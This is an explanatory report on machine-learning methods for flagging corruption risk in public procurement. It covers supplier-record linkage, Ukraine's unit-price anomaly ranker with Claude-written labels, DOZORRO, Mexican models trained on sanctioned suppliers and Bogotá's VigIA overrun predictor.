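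Without such an ID, the analyst has to compare names. One simple method divides the number of words two names share by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose Northvale's supplier appears as "Norsalt Ltd", and the sanctions register contains "Norsalt Limited" and "Norsalt Holdings Ltd". The first pair shares one word out of three and scores 0.33, while the second shares two out of three and scores 0.67, so the program picks the wrong company. Changing "Limited" to "Ltd" beforehand raises the correct match's score to 1, but real registers need many such rules. Curbing Corruption in Procurement reports that officials may enter the same company's name in hundreds of ways.

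Linkage errors can corrupt the labels a model learns from. Suppose 100 of 10,000 suppliers are sanctioned, and name matching finds 90 of them but also wrongly matches 1% of the other 9,900. The table would then list 189 suppliers as sanctioned, and more than half of them (99) would be mislabeled. No choice of classifier can fix these errors, and testing may not reveal them if the test labels come from the same matching.

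Inconsistent IDs also weaken the dominant-supplier flag. If €400,000 of Norsalt's €600,000 in awards appears under one ID and €200,000 under another, its 60% share of Northvale's spending is split into shares of 40% and 20%. Neither reaches the 50% cut-off, so Norsalt is not flagged.

In *A Pipeline for Integrating and Analyzing Public Business Data in Albania*, Muca, Bani and Alla (2026) collected Albanian procurement records from 2006 to 2025 and found 10,341 companies that had won at least one contract. They used the companies' official ID, the NIPT, to link these records to the national business register, so they did not have to rely on names.

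Although the linkage was good, Muca and colleagues had no official record of which companies were risky, so they created labels from signals in the procurement data and trained classifiers to predict them. Gradient boosting reached an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.27 when they shuffled the labels. They had removed the columns used directly to create the label, but the remaining columns could still be related to it. The high score therefore shows that the model can largely reproduce the researchers' own rule. Muca and colleagues accept this limit and call the results exploratory.

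Some governments are making IDs compulsory. According to *New legislative requirements under the Procurement Act 2023*, British buyers have had to include a supplier's unique ID in notices for many smaller contracts since 1 April 2026. Wales already had such a rule. The owner of a sanctioned company can still register a new company and get a new ID. To detect this, an analyst also needs a register of the people who ultimately own each company. OCDS has optional fields for these owners, and Salazar's list includes a flag for bidders that share an owner.

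### Arachne and the proposed EU procurement law

The EU already has a shared tool for this kind of screening, called Arachne+. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* describes it as a data-mining and risk-scoring tool for detecting and preventing fraud, conflicts of interest and irregularities in procurement. The 2024 recast of the Financial Regulation, the law on spending the EU budget, provides for a common system of this type. The regulation's new duties for member states begin with programmes financed from 2028.

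A second law, the Public Procurement Act, could extend the use of such tools. The European Commission proposed it in September 2026 to replace three existing directives. Buyers would have to take proportionate measures against fraud, collusion and favouritism, including using tools such as Arachne+. High-risk purchases would need electronic integrity declarations. The announcement, *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*, also describes a digital marketplace that would connect national purchasing platforms and let companies submit their documents only once.

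The proposal would also address part of the coverage problem. According to *From three Directives to one Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, every member state would have a national data space that feeds the EU one. A draft leaked over the summer would have required data on contracts of €10,000 or more. The Open Contracting Partnership welcomed that threshold but pointed out that the draft budgeted no money for the national systems that would have to meet it.

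None of this will improve the data soon. At the end of October, *Public Procurement Act* (2026), from the free software campaign group FSFE, reported that the proposal was with the European Parliament and the Council, which can still change it. The law would apply only two years after it enters into force. Until then, models of EU procurement will have to rely mostly on TED and whatever individual countries publish.

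### Filling in the table with a language model

A language model could extract facts from documents to help check two of Salazar's flags, unreasonable eligibility criteria and technical specifications that seem tailored to one supplier. Both flags require someone to compare a tender's documents with those of similar tenders. Salazar suggests starting with the types of goods that attract the most single bids, then reading the specifications. A language model could read far more specifications than a person could. It could also extract bid counts, dates and company numbers from scanned notices.

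Even a low error rate in reading notices can produce many false single-bid flags. Suppose a language model extracts bid counts from 10,000 scanned notices, 1,500 of which had a single bid, and misclassifies 2% of the single-bid tenders and 2% of the competitive ones. It would correctly flag 1,470 single-bid tenders, but would also wrongly flag 170 of the 8,500 competitive ones, so about one flag in ten would be false.

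The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose all 170 came from one buyer whose old form the model misreads. If that buyer had 400 notices and 60 genuine single bids, its single-bid rate would jump from 15% to 57.5%, and the form alone might put it at the top of an auditor's list. Each of the 170 contracts would gain 0.4 on the index described above. If the analyst then set the index's weights by regression on the same bid counts, the errors could also change the scores of contracts that the language model had read correctly.

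A plausible wrong number can do more damage than a blank. XGBoost learns how to treat missing values, but it cannot detect that a bid count of 1 should have been 4. The language model should leave a field empty when the scan is unclear. Agencies can also store each extracted value separately from the official one, with its source page and wording, so that an auditor can check it. Hand-checking a few notices from every buyer would be more likely to reveal the problem with the old form than checking the same total number of notices chosen at random from the whole table.

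## Ukraine: ranking suspicious unit prices

Most red flags describe how a buyer ran a purchase. A buyer could hold an open tender, attract several bids and still pay four times the usual price for sugar. A model built only on such flags could miss the overpayment.

*Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, 2026) looks for overpricing item by item. The data come from Prozorro, Ukraine's electronic procurement system, which publishes its records in OCDS. Buyers announced 207,000 purchases worth 463 billion hryvnias (UAH) on Prozorro in the last quarter of 2025. The study covers 16,103 food items, 93% of them published between 10 and 24 September 2026.

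The method finds unusual prices with simple statistics and ranks them with gradient boosting. Claude supplied the labels for training and testing the ranker. The study did not compare the ranker with a language model, and these labels would not have allowed a fair comparison, because Claude would have been tested against its own answers.

### Comparing like with like

Buyers price the same food per kilogram, per jar or per pack. A program with hand-written rules reads pack sizes from the item descriptions and converts each price to a price per kilogram or litre. For example, a 480 g jar of tomato paste at UAH 141.75 becomes UAH 295 per kilogram (141.75 ÷ 0.48).

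The program then groups items with the same unit and eight-digit product code. If a group has fewer than ten items, the program merges it into the broader five-digit category, and then into the four-digit class if necessary. One code can cover very different goods, such as yoghurt and hard cheese, so the program tries to split groups of 30 or more items by item description. It clusters descriptions with similar words, giving more weight to words that appear in few descriptions.

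Babarytskyi and colleagues chose this older text method over neural sentence embeddings because it is fast and lets an auditor see why the program compared two items. The descriptions are also short, with a median of three words.

This leaves 15,034 items in 320 groups, with a median of 24 items per group. The other 1,069 items get no score because they have too few comparable purchases, so a missing score does not mean that the price is normal.

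### Finding unusual prices

Within each group, the program measures how far a price is from the median:

z = (ln price − ln median) / max(1.4826 × MAD, 0.15)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the group's log prices and their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. On a log scale, a price four times the median is as far from the median as a price one quarter of it.

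One record in the study is for sugar at UAH 140 per kilogram, when the median for its product code was UAH 35. Suppose its comparison group had the same median and a MAD of 0.2. The numerator is ln(140/35) = 1.386, the denominator is 1.4826 × 0.2 = 0.297, and z is 4.7. The program would flag the sugar because it flags any item whose z is at least 4 or at most −4.

The same overprice can be normal in one group and suspicious in another:

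| Price ÷ group median | z if MAD is 0.2 | z in a very uniform group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 16.6 |

The last column uses the minimum denominator of 0.15, which stops the program from flagging ordinary variation where nearly everyone pays the same price.

The median is more reliable than the mean here because some recorded prices are absurd. One buyer entered frozen fish at UAH 231,800 per kilogram, apparently the total for the whole lot, when the usual price was UAH 190. In a group with 23 other purchases at UAH 190, that record would raise the mean to about UAH 9,840 and leave the median unchanged. The program flags such extremes separately and excludes them before calculating the median and MAD. It treats a log price as extreme if it falls outside the middle half of the group by more than three times the width of that half (the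 interquartile range).

A third rule flags items with a z of at least 3 if their combination of price, quantity and month is also unusual. The data cover about two weeks, so the month could not contribute much.

The method compares prices only with those paid by other public buyers, so it cannot detect overpricing that affects a whole group. If a cartel doubled the price of butter everywhere, the median would double too.

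### A ranker that respects the size of the deviation

An unusual price may have an innocent explanation. One buyer paid UAH 115 per kilogram for pasta when the median price was UAH 45, but the pasta was whole-grain, which costs more. The second stage therefore learns from labelled items which deviations a reviewer is likely to confirm.

The ranker is a gradient-boosting model with 19 features, including the size of the group, the quantity bought, how much the description differs from others in the group, and z. No feature identifies the product, so the researchers could also apply the ranker to foods that were not in its training data.

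An early version of the model gave an item at twelve times the usual price a lower score than items with moderate deviations. Boosted trees do not automatically score larger deviations as more suspicious, and the labelled sample contained only 54 confirmed items. If a few of the largest deviations in such a sample have innocent explanations, a tree can learn to give low scores to new items with similarly large deviations. The item at twelve times the usual price also had a converted pack size, which put it in a smaller subset of the examples.

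Babarytskyi and colleagues fixed this with a monotone constraint, which prevents the score from falling when one chosen feature rises and the others stay the same. In training, the algorithm rejects any split that would give larger deviations a lower value, and limits later splits so that they cannot reverse the order. Each tree's output then rises or stays level as the deviation grows, and so does the sum of the outputs.

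Despite the constraint, the score could fall as a price rises. The constraint applies to the absolute size of z and the flag for extremes, but a higher price also changes the signed z and the ratio to the median, which are unconstrained. An auditor could check whether the score falls by raising the price in a few records and scoring them again.

### Shapley values on the auditor's screen

The system explains each score with Shapley values, which divide the difference between an item's risk and the average risk of a comparison set among the features. The comparison set is 100 items with low scores. For a feature j, the value is

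φ_j = average over all orders of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features that come before j in a given order, and v(S) is the average risk when the features in S take the item's values and the rest take values from the comparison set.

Suppose a simpler model had only two features, the price deviation and the description. The comparison items have an average risk of 5. Inserting only the item's deviation raises this to 75, inserting only its description raises it to 15, and inserting both raises it to 95. The deviation adds 70 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 75. The description adds 20 points or 10, so its value is 15. The two values sum to 90, the difference between 95 and 5.

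The 19 features have 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible combinations. Instead of evaluating them all, the system samples 24 random orderings of the features for each item. The results differ by about one risk point on average from a calculation with 2,000 orderings. The top three features match that calculation 85% of the time, and the mismatches are in second and third place.

The screen shows the auditor the contributions in risk points, under names such as "strength of deviation from the group median", next to a plain-language explanation and comparable purchases. It never uses the word "violation". The auditor then records a verdict and a reason, and a second auditor must approve the verdict.

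For most flagged items, the size of the price deviation is the main reason for the score. It contributes 69 points on average, while the next feature, the difference in descriptions, contributes 9. Shapley values describe how the model reached its score, so they cannot reveal a bad comparison. If the program compares vanilla sugar with ordinary sugar, the explanation will correctly attribute the high score to the price difference, even though the two products should not have been grouped together.

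### How well the ranking works

The researchers drew 400 items for labelling: the 50 riskiest according to the first version of their system, 100 of the other items it had flagged, and 250 it had not flagged. Flagged items make up a far larger share of the sample than of the full data, so the researchers weighted the results, counting each unflagged item in the sample as about 60 in the full data. The ranker's scores come from cross-validation, in which no model scores an item it has trained on.

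| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Screening plus ranker | 0.81 |
| Full screening stage alone | 0.54 |
| Best simple rule | 0.51 |
| First version of the system | 0.49 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.40 |

The simple rule flags log prices more than three standard deviations from the mean of a broad product class. Isolation Forest is a general anomaly detector. The ranker is probably better than the simple rule on these labels, but the size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.44.

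Grouping also affects the screening stage, whose average precision falls from 0.54 to 0.38 without product codes and to 0.36 without the split by description.

At its chosen cut-off, the ranker has a precision of 64% and a recall of 80%, compared with 34% and 78% for the first version. When trained on all the labels, the model flags 292 of the 15,034 items, few enough for a small audit team to work through. Scoring the entire set takes about 38 seconds.

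A second test used known errors. The researchers altered 3% of the prices and counted how many each method caught.

| Altered price | Simple rule | Screening | Ranker | Ranker plus all extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 times, or about half | 1% | 49% | 33% | 38% |
| 5 or 10 times, or a tenth or fifth | 18% | 79% | 68% | 74% |
| 1,000 times, or a thousandth | 92% | 90% | 74% | 89% |
| Lot total entered as unit price | 70% | 91% | 80% | 89% |

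The ranker misses a quarter of the thousandfold errors, which are the easiest to recognise. This suggests that its other features can outweigh even a huge deviation. The screening figures somewhat overstate how well screening works, because the researchers had tuned the screening thresholds on similar errors in the same food data. But screening also ranked the errors better than the ranker did on farm products, which the researchers had not used for tuning or training.

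The system therefore shows the learned risk and a warning of a likely data error as separate signals. In a selection of butter, milk and oils, 49 items had a high risk, and the warning added 15 more that the ranker would have left out.

Neither signal measures the money at stake. The sugar cost UAH 105 per kilogram more than the median, but the buyer wanted only 50 kg, so the total excess was UAH 5,250. An agency could multiply the excess price by the quantity to decide which flagged items to check first.

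### Claude as the annotator

Claude labelled all 400 items, following written instructions to confirm an item if an auditor should examine its price, for example because it was more than about twice the typical price and the description did not explain why. The labels therefore show which prices deserve a check and are not findings of corruption.

Of the 54 items Claude confirmed, 31 were data errors. One buyer listed butter at UAH 83.6 per kilogram, about a fifth of the usual price, but the figure was for a 200 g pack, so the real price was an ordinary UAH 418 per kilogram. Finding such mistakes is useful because they distort spending statistics and can hide real overpricing. But only the other 23 items had suspicious prices without an obvious data error, and some of those prices were too low.

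The labels may also have been affected by anchoring, the tendency for a judgment to move towards a figure or answer seen beforehand. In the first round, Claude saw the earlier system's decision and risk score for each item. In a second, "blind" round, it saw neither, and the share of items it confirmed fell from 52% to 42% among the riskiest and from 37% to 32% among the other flagged items.

Anchoring may not explain the whole drop. The blind round also used different reference prices and a different layout, and the researchers had not recorded which version of Claude labelled the first round. Claude confirmed four unflagged items in the first round and one in the blind round, whereas anchoring on "not flagged" should have made it confirm fewer in the first. The blind round was not fully independent, because Claude had access to the project's files and to information about the study's purpose.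 Claude had also helped to design the detector, so the labels and the method may share mistakes.

The only human check was by the study's first author, who is not a professional auditor and who labelled 80 of the items without seeing Claude's answers. The two agreed on 82% of the 78 items that both could judge. Cohen's kappa corrects this for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

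Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement here, so κ = (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The main result changes when the human's labels replace Claude's on those items. The ranker's average precision falls to 0.48, and its gain over the simple rule falls to 0.09, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.30, which is no longer statistically significant. Much of this change comes from six unflagged items that Claude had rejected and the human confirmed as suspicious. Together they represent about 360 items in the full data. The weighted estimate of the number of suspicious items rises from about 270 under Claude's labels to about 650 after the substitution.

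The human labels are not necessarily more accurate than Claude's. The human confirmed 12 items that Claude did not, and most were goods with misleading reference prices, such as dry yeast shown beside fresh yeast. The human took the reference prices literally, while Claude allowed for the difference between the products, so its general knowledge may have made it the better annotator in these cases. Determining which labels are more accurate would require verdicts from professional auditors who have not seen the system's scores.

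The choice of labels also affects how many buyers come under suspicion. In the test with altered prices, a ranker trained on the human-corrected labels flagged 8.7% of food items, while one trained on Claude's labels flagged 3.6%. Babarytskyi and colleagues plan to retrain the system only once or twice a year, after checking the new verdicts, because seeing the system's scores may also shift auditors' verdicts towards them.

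### DOZORRO's scores for whole tenders

Ukraine already had a better-known project, DOZORRO, in which civil-society groups monitor Prozorro. Its machine-learning model scores whole tenders instead of individual prices. According to Transparency International Ukraine's *DOZORRO artificial intelligence to find violations in ProZorro* (2018), 20 experts labelled about 3,500 tenders as risky or not, without seeing the amounts or the buyers' names. The model learned from these labels and sent high-risk tenders to the monitoring groups, whose findings were meant to improve it further.

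The developers wanted an alternative to the State Audit Service's 35 published risk indicators, because officials can learn to avoid triggering fixed criteria. But a model that learns only from the tenders it flags gets no feedback on the ones it misses. Keeping the model's formula secret also makes it harder for an accused buyer to challenge a score.

In the beta test, the developers reported finding 26% more tenders with an unjustified choice of winner, 37% more with groundless disqualifications and 298% more with collusion. They did not give the underlying counts, so the 298% increase could be a few cases or hundreds. They also reported 90% accuracy, which means little without knowing what share of the tenders were risky.

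Later results cover the whole monitoring programme. *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review from the Norwegian anti-corruption centre U4, presents DOZORRO as an effective AI tool and reports that its team found violations in 89 of 165 procedures in July 2025. That figure does not show how many of the cases the model found, or how many the team would have found without it.

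The programme's recent work relies heavily on people comparing prices. Transparency International Ukraine's *In six months DOZORRO helped the state save over UAH 383 million* (2026) credits the savings to experts' calculations and appeals to buyers, and does not mention machine learning. In June 2026 the experts checked 92 procurements and found likely overpayments in 42, totalling UAH 208.1 million.

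A unit-price screen would easily detect some of these overpayments but miss others. Panels for a kindergarten near Kharkiv cost more than three times the market price, which would give a z of just over 4 in a group with a MAD of 0.2. In a sewer project in Pavlohrad, the largest likely overpayment was on pipes priced only about 20% above the market. Their z would be 0.6, far too low to flag, but the project needed so many pipes that the overpayment could have exceeded UAH 4 million.

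## Mexico and Colombia: learning from sanctions, overruns and delays

The Ukrainian price ranker learned from labels that Claude had written. Researchers in Mexico and Colombia instead used labels that governments had already recorded, which were sanctions against suppliers in Mexico and mainly cost overruns and delays in Colombia. None of these researchers tested a language model, so their results show how well classical methods work on procurement tables but not whether a language model would do better. The best models in Mexico were random forests, not boosted trees.

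### Sanctioned companies as labels

*Learning from sanctioned government suppliers* (Medina-Hernández, Kertész and Fazekas, 2025) studies 2.3 million contracts that Mexican public bodies awarded to 259,534 suppliers with federal money between 2011 and 2022. The labels came from two government lists: the tax authority's list of companies that issued invoices for fake transactions, and the Ministry of Public Administration's list of suppliers it has sanctioned for corruption in public contracting. Of the 14,535 companies on the lists, only 1,673 had contracts in the data, 748 from the tax list and 925 from the ministry's.

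The lists name companies, not contracts, so the researchers labelled every contract of a listed company as fraudulent, including those signed years before the sanction. To check whether this was reasonable, they compared contracts signed before and after the sanctions. Only 283 of the companies had contracts after being sanctioned, and those contracts had red flags much like those on the earlier contracts. Each company's contracts were also similar from year to year.

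Similar contracts may not all be corrupt, because a company that cheated one hospital may have supplied others honestly. Almost half of the labelled companies come from the tax list, and a company can issue false invoices without rigging a tender.

The labelled contracts make up between 2.2% and 5% of each year's total. The others have not been confirmed clean, and some of their suppliers may still be under investigation.

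### How suppliers leak from training into testing

In an earlier study, *A machine learning model to identify corruption in México’s public procurement contracts*, Aldana, Falcón-Cortés and Larralde (2022) used similar lists of companies and 1.54 million contracts from 2013 to 2020. They labelled 33,494 contracts corrupt and all the rest non-corrupt, citing the presumption of innocence. They knew some corrupt contracts would end up in the second group but expected them to be too few to matter.

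Their model, which they call a hyper-forest, combines the votes of 45 random forests. Each forest learns from all the corrupt contracts in the training data and an equal number of randomly chosen others. In testing, the model correctly identified 87% of the corrupt contracts and 92% of the others, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. Removing seven weak features raised the first two figures to 88% and 94%, which the OECD cites.

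The paper also reports a precision of 0.99, which is the share of contracts predicted to be clean that are clean. In the paper's example, 97 of every 1,000 contracts are flagged as corrupt and 19 of those flags are correct, a precision of about 20%.

Even these results are probably too optimistic, because Aldana and colleagues divided contracts at random between training and testing, so contracts from one company could appear in both sets. Many of the 19 features describe the relationship between a buyer and a supplier, such as the total the buyer paid that supplier, and these can have the same value for every contract between the two.

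Suppose a hospital signs five contracts with one supplier in a year and pays it $1,482,310 in total. Half of all contracts go into the training data. If one of the five is in the test set, there is a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) that at least one of the other four is in the training data. A decision tree can use the $1,482,310 total to match the test contract to those in the training data and copy their label. This only works for suppliers in the training data, so it doesn't help with a supplier that nobody has investigated.

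Medina-Hernández and colleagues criticise the earlier study for this risk and split the data by company, so no supplier appears in both training and testing. The top 5% of suppliers hold almost 64% of the contracts, and a model trained on all of these might learn to recognise big companies instead of suspicious ones. The researchers therefore keep at most about 22 contracts from each of the largest suppliers in the training data. They leave the test data unchanged because an agency would have to screen every contract.

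### Learning without confirmed clean contracts

The newer study tested two methods of positive-unlabelled learning. The first is bagging, which Mordelet and Vert (2010) developed in *A bagging SVM to learn from positive and unlabeled examples* for problems such as finding disease genes. For contracts, it works as follows.

1. Take all the labelled contracts and a random draw of K unlabelled ones.
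2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. Use it to score the unlabelled contracts that were not in the draw.
4. Repeat many times and average each contract's scores.

The third step leaves out the drawn contracts because some of them involve undetected corruption, and the classifier has just been trained to treat them as clean.

The method benefits from draws that happen to contain few or no corrupt contracts. If 5% of the unlabelled contracts are corrupt, a draw of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none, compared with 0.6% for a draw of 100. In general, the corrupt share of a draw of K contracts has mean γ and variance γ(1 − γ)/K, so it varies more in smaller draws. The classifiers then differ more, which makes averaging them more useful. But smaller draws also give each classifier fewer examples, so K needs tuning.

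The hyper-forest was already close to this method, since it also combined all the labelled contracts with random draws of the others and pooled the results. Its assumption that unlabelled contracts are clean may therefore have distorted its results less than the leak between suppliers did.

The second method is a random forest that chooses its splits by Hellinger distance, from Ortega Vázquez, vanden Broucke and De Weerdt (2023), in *Hellinger distance decision trees for PU learning in imbalanced data sets*. It first estimates how many corrupt contracts each group contains:

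P = min(L/c, T)

Here L is the number of labelled contracts in the group, T is the total number of contracts in it, and c is the share of all corrupt contracts that have a label. The user has to assume an overall corruption rate to calculate c. If 2.5% of contracts are labelled and the assumed rate is 5%, then c is 0.5, and each labelled contract stands for two corrupt ones. An invented split might look like this:

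| Branch | Contracts | Labelled | Estimated corrupt | Estimated clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,200 | 150 | 300 | 900 |
| Right | 8,800 | 100 | 200 | 8,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 250 | 500 | 9,500 |

The algorithm then measures how differently the split divides the two classes:

HD = √[(√(N_left/N) − √(P_left/P))² + (√(N_right/N) − √(P_right/P))²]

N is the estimated number of clean contracts. The left branch receives 300 of the 500 corrupt contracts but only 900 of the 9,500 clean ones, so the distance is 0.565. It would be 0 if the split divided both classes in the same proportions, and about 1.41 if it separated them perfectly. The formula uses only shares within each class, so multiplying the number of clean contracts by ten and dividing them in the same proportions would not change the distance. The Gini index, which ordinary random forests commonly use, depends on the balance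 between the classes and tends to favour the larger one.

The correction for hidden corruption makes little difference in this example because hidden cases are a small part of the large unlabelled group. Treating all the unlabelled contracts as clean would give a distance of 0.545. For Mexico, the researchers chose an assumed corruption rate of 5% because it made the model work well in tuning, so it isn't an estimate of how much corruption there is.

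Both methods assume the even enforcement discussed earlier, in which every corrupt contract is equally likely to be labelled. Ortega Vázquez and colleagues point out that this is often false for fraud, since a fraudster who behaves like an honest customer is less likely to be caught. Medina-Hernández and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their data.

Positive-unlabelled learning also works with boosted trees. In *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning*, Goryunova, Baklanov and Ianovski (2021) applied it to 1.36 million small Russian auctions, using CatBoost as the first step. They reversed the usual roles, treating auctions with several bidders as confirmed fair and those with one bidder as unlabelled. At least 54% of the single-bidder auctions did not resemble the competitive ones. These may include honest monopolies as well as corrupt deals,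 and the researchers had no outside evidence to separate the two. They also acknowledge that some auctions with several bidders are rigged.

### How well the Mexican model ranks contracts

The Hellinger forest clearly did best in the Mexican test. The Corruption Risk Index, the hand-made score described earlier, did worse than a random ranking.

| Ranking method | Average lift |
|---|---|
| Hellinger forest | 2.3 |
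| Random order | 1 |
| Corruption Risk Index | 0.63 |
| Positive-unlabelled bagging | 0.55 |

The average covers lists of every length, from one contract to all of them. If 3% of all contracts belong to sanctioned companies, a lift of 2.3 means that about 7% of the contracts on the list do. An auditor would work from the top of the list, where the lift could be quite different from the average.

The paper also reports that the forest captures 32% more known positives than random guessing, meaning 32 percentage points, again averaged over every list length. For example, a list of 20% of the contracts might include 52% of the labelled ones, where a random list would include 20%. If 3% of contracts are labelled, even a perfect ranking could beat random guessing by only about 48 points on this average.

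This figure can be converted into an area under the ROC curve. If π is the share of contracts with a label, then

area = (average gain + 0.5 − π/2) / (1 − π)

A gain of 0.32 with π at 3% gives an area of about 0.83, compared with 0.94 for the hyper-forest. Removing the leak may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also used different years, features and lists of companies.

Bagging's score looks worse than it should because of how the researchers treated ties. The method gave about half of the test contracts the same top score, and a tied group gets no credit until its last contract, so the lift is zero over the first half of the list. Since the overall average is 0.55, the lift must average about 1.1 over the second half, which is slightly better than chance. A method that can't rank half of the contracts is still of little use to an auditor. But the researchers used bagging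 with a support vector machine, and decision trees might have produced fewer ties.

The study also lacks a comparison with an ordinary random forest or a boosted-tree model on the same split, so the result doesn't show that the positive-unlabelled correction helped. Most of the forest's advantage over the index could come simply from learning from labels.

In a stricter test that imitated real use, the researchers trained the model on the early years of a presidency, hid the sanctions that came later, and ranked the contracts of a later year. The average lift was 2.31 for 2017, under Enrique Peña Nieto, and 1.81 for 2021, under Andrés Manuel López Obrador. However, the features are yearly totals and averages, so those for a contract signed in March depend on what happened up to December. The model can help auditors choose among last year's contracts, but it would need new features to screen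 a tender before the award.

### Network features and the choice of whom to audit

Seven of the model's ten most important features describe a supplier's or buyer's place in the contracting network, in which a line connects each buyer to each of its suppliers. The most important is supplier coreness, which measures how deep in the network a supplier is. To calculate a simple version, a program removes everyone with only one connection, then anyone who now has only one, and so on. Suppose suppliers A and B both sell to the same two buyers, and supplier C sells to only one of them. The program removes C first. A, B and both buyers still have two connections each, so they form a core. The model's version gives more weight to connections with many contracts.

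The second feature is eigenvector centrality, which is high for suppliers that share buyers with other well-connected suppliers:

v_i = (1/λ) Σ A_ij v_j

Here v_i is supplier i's score, A_ij is 1 if suppliers i and j share a buyer and 0 otherwise, and λ is a scaling constant. Each score depends on the others, so a program solves for them all together.

Contracts with suppliers near the core received higher risk scores. Medina-Hernández and colleagues suggest that suppliers who share many buyers may be coordinating with each other. A simpler possible explanation is that companies in the core have more contracts and so more chances of being caught. If every contract has a 0.1% chance of leading to a sanction, a company with five contracts has a 0.5% chance of being sanctioned and one with 500 has a 39% chance, even if their contracts are equally honest. Capping large suppliers in training limits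 how many examples each one contributes, but it does not change which companies the government sanctioned.

Aldana and colleagues also found that features of the buyer-supplier relationship mattered more than those of individual contracts. The most important was spending per active week, the amount a buyer paid a supplier divided by the number of weeks in which they signed contracts. These features can also identify a company when a random split puts its contracts in both the training and test data, so their importance in that study may be inflated. The newer study is better evidence because its test companies were new to the model.

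The traditional red flags had less influence, partly because of missing data. The number of bidders was missing for 87.9% of the contracts, so the single-bid flag could contribute little. Red flags were more useful when averaged over all of a supplier's contracts than when applied to single contracts, which is unsurprising because the labels were also assigned to suppliers.

The results for direct awards show how enforcement can shape a model. These awards make up 74.8% of the Mexican contracts and appear on standard red-flag lists because they involve no competition. A larger share of direct awards raised the risk score, as expected, among suppliers that won fewer than half of their contracts this way, but lowered it among those that won more than 90% this way.

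Medina-Hernández and colleagues think the reason is that open tenders leave more records, so auditors find more to sanction. The model may rate a supplier that relies entirely on direct awards as low-risk because few people have checked it. This also helps explain the poor result for the Corruption Risk Index, which gives direct awards a high score. The index may be flagging contracts that the government rarely investigates, and these would count as errors in a test based on sanctions.

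Political bias is also possible, but the researchers consider it limited because the data cover two rival administrations, and the second could investigate the first. They still recommend using the model alongside red flags, because much high-level favouritism is formally legal and never leads to a sanction.

### VigIA: predicting overruns in Bogotá

Researchers in Colombia avoided the sanctions problem by predicting whether a contract would need more money or time than agreed, which Bogotá's purchasing platform records whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. *VigIA* (Andrés Salazar, Pérez and Gallego, 2024) describes their tool, built for the Veeduría Distrital, an independent office that monitors the city government. The office's 2020 budget was only 0.1% of the city's.

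The data cover 87,027 contracts due to finish by the end of 2020, and 34.3% of them had an overrun or a delay. The researchers compared logistic regression with a random forest and limited each model to a few variables so that investigators could understand the results. The forest had an area under the ROC curve of 0.943 for overruns, compared with 0.821 for logistic regression. For delays, its area was 0.936.

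One warning sign of an overrun was a contract signed 20 days or more after its official start. Overruns were also more likely when the supplier had been on the platform for less than about seven and a half months.

The high scores depend partly on information that arrives too late to prevent overruns or delays. Four of the seven variables in the overrun model measure the time between contract dates, and two of those use the actual start and end dates of the work. The delay model uses those dates too. If the contract allowed 200 days and the work took 300, the table already contains the delay that the model is supposed to predict.

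The researchers therefore built another forest that predicts overruns using only what officials know by the time of signing. Its eight variables include the contract's value, the number of invited suppliers, and how long the supplier has been registered.

| Measure | All variables | Known by signing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| Recall | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Precision in a balanced test | 89.5% | about 76% |
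| Precision if 15% of contracts have overruns | about 60% | about 36% |

The first three rows come from data that the researchers resampled to contain equal numbers of contracts with and without overruns. In the real data, at most about 18% had overruns. The last row adjusts the results to a more realistic rate of 15%. At that rate, nearly two out of three early warnings would be false, but the early model would still find overruns more than twice as often as random checks.

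The researchers resampled the data before dividing it into training and test sets. If they did this by copying contracts with overruns, copies of the same contract could be in both sets, and the forest would again be tested on cases it was trained on. They also downloaded the data in February 2021, after the contracts had ended. If the platform had by then replaced any original contract values with higher ones, the value column would also reveal the overrun. An agency should check both points before relying on these figures.

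Much of the forest's accuracy also comes from professional services contracts, which Bogotá's public bodies often use to hire staff. These contracts tend to be small and similar to each other. The forest's accuracy on them was 88.3%, compared with 79.2% on all other contracts, including public works. An overrun on a staff contract may only mean that the office kept someone on for longer.

For possible corruption, VigIA has a separate index made of 11 yes-or-no flags. They include a single bid, a direct award, an unusually short or long decision period, and a supplier with earlier overruns. The index is the share of flags present. A second version takes account of the contract's value:

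weighted index = index × ln(value + 1)/α

The constant α is 17.51 for professional services and 18.11 for other contracts. Suppose two public works contracts each have four flags, giving an index of 0.364. If one is worth 20 million pesos and the other 1 billion, their weighted scores are about 0.34 and 0.42. The second contract is worth 50 times as much, but its score is only 23% higher, so the formula gives fairly little weight to the money at risk.

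The index also separates ordinary contracts poorly: in 2020 the middle half of contracts had three or four flags. It works better for finding extremes, such as the public bodies whose contracts averaged seven flags. The researchers did not test the index against confirmed corruption.

VigIA is the only one of these projects with a clear connection to an oversight office. The Veeduría proposed it, won funding from the development bank CAF in a contest with more than 80 entries, and received the finished web application. Andrés Salazar and colleagues leave its effect on investigators' work to future research, so there is no published evidence that it helped investigators find more problems.

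### Sanctions or overruns?

The Mexican and Bogotá models are trained to find different things, so their accuracy scores cannot show which is better at detecting corruption.

| | Sanctions in Mexico | Overruns and delays in Bogotá |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts labelled | 2.2% to 5% a year | 34.3% |
| What the label applies to | Every contract of a listed company | The contract itself |
| When it becomes known | After an investigation | When officials change the contract |
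| Main weakness | Misses wrongdoing that nobody investigated | Includes many innocent changes |

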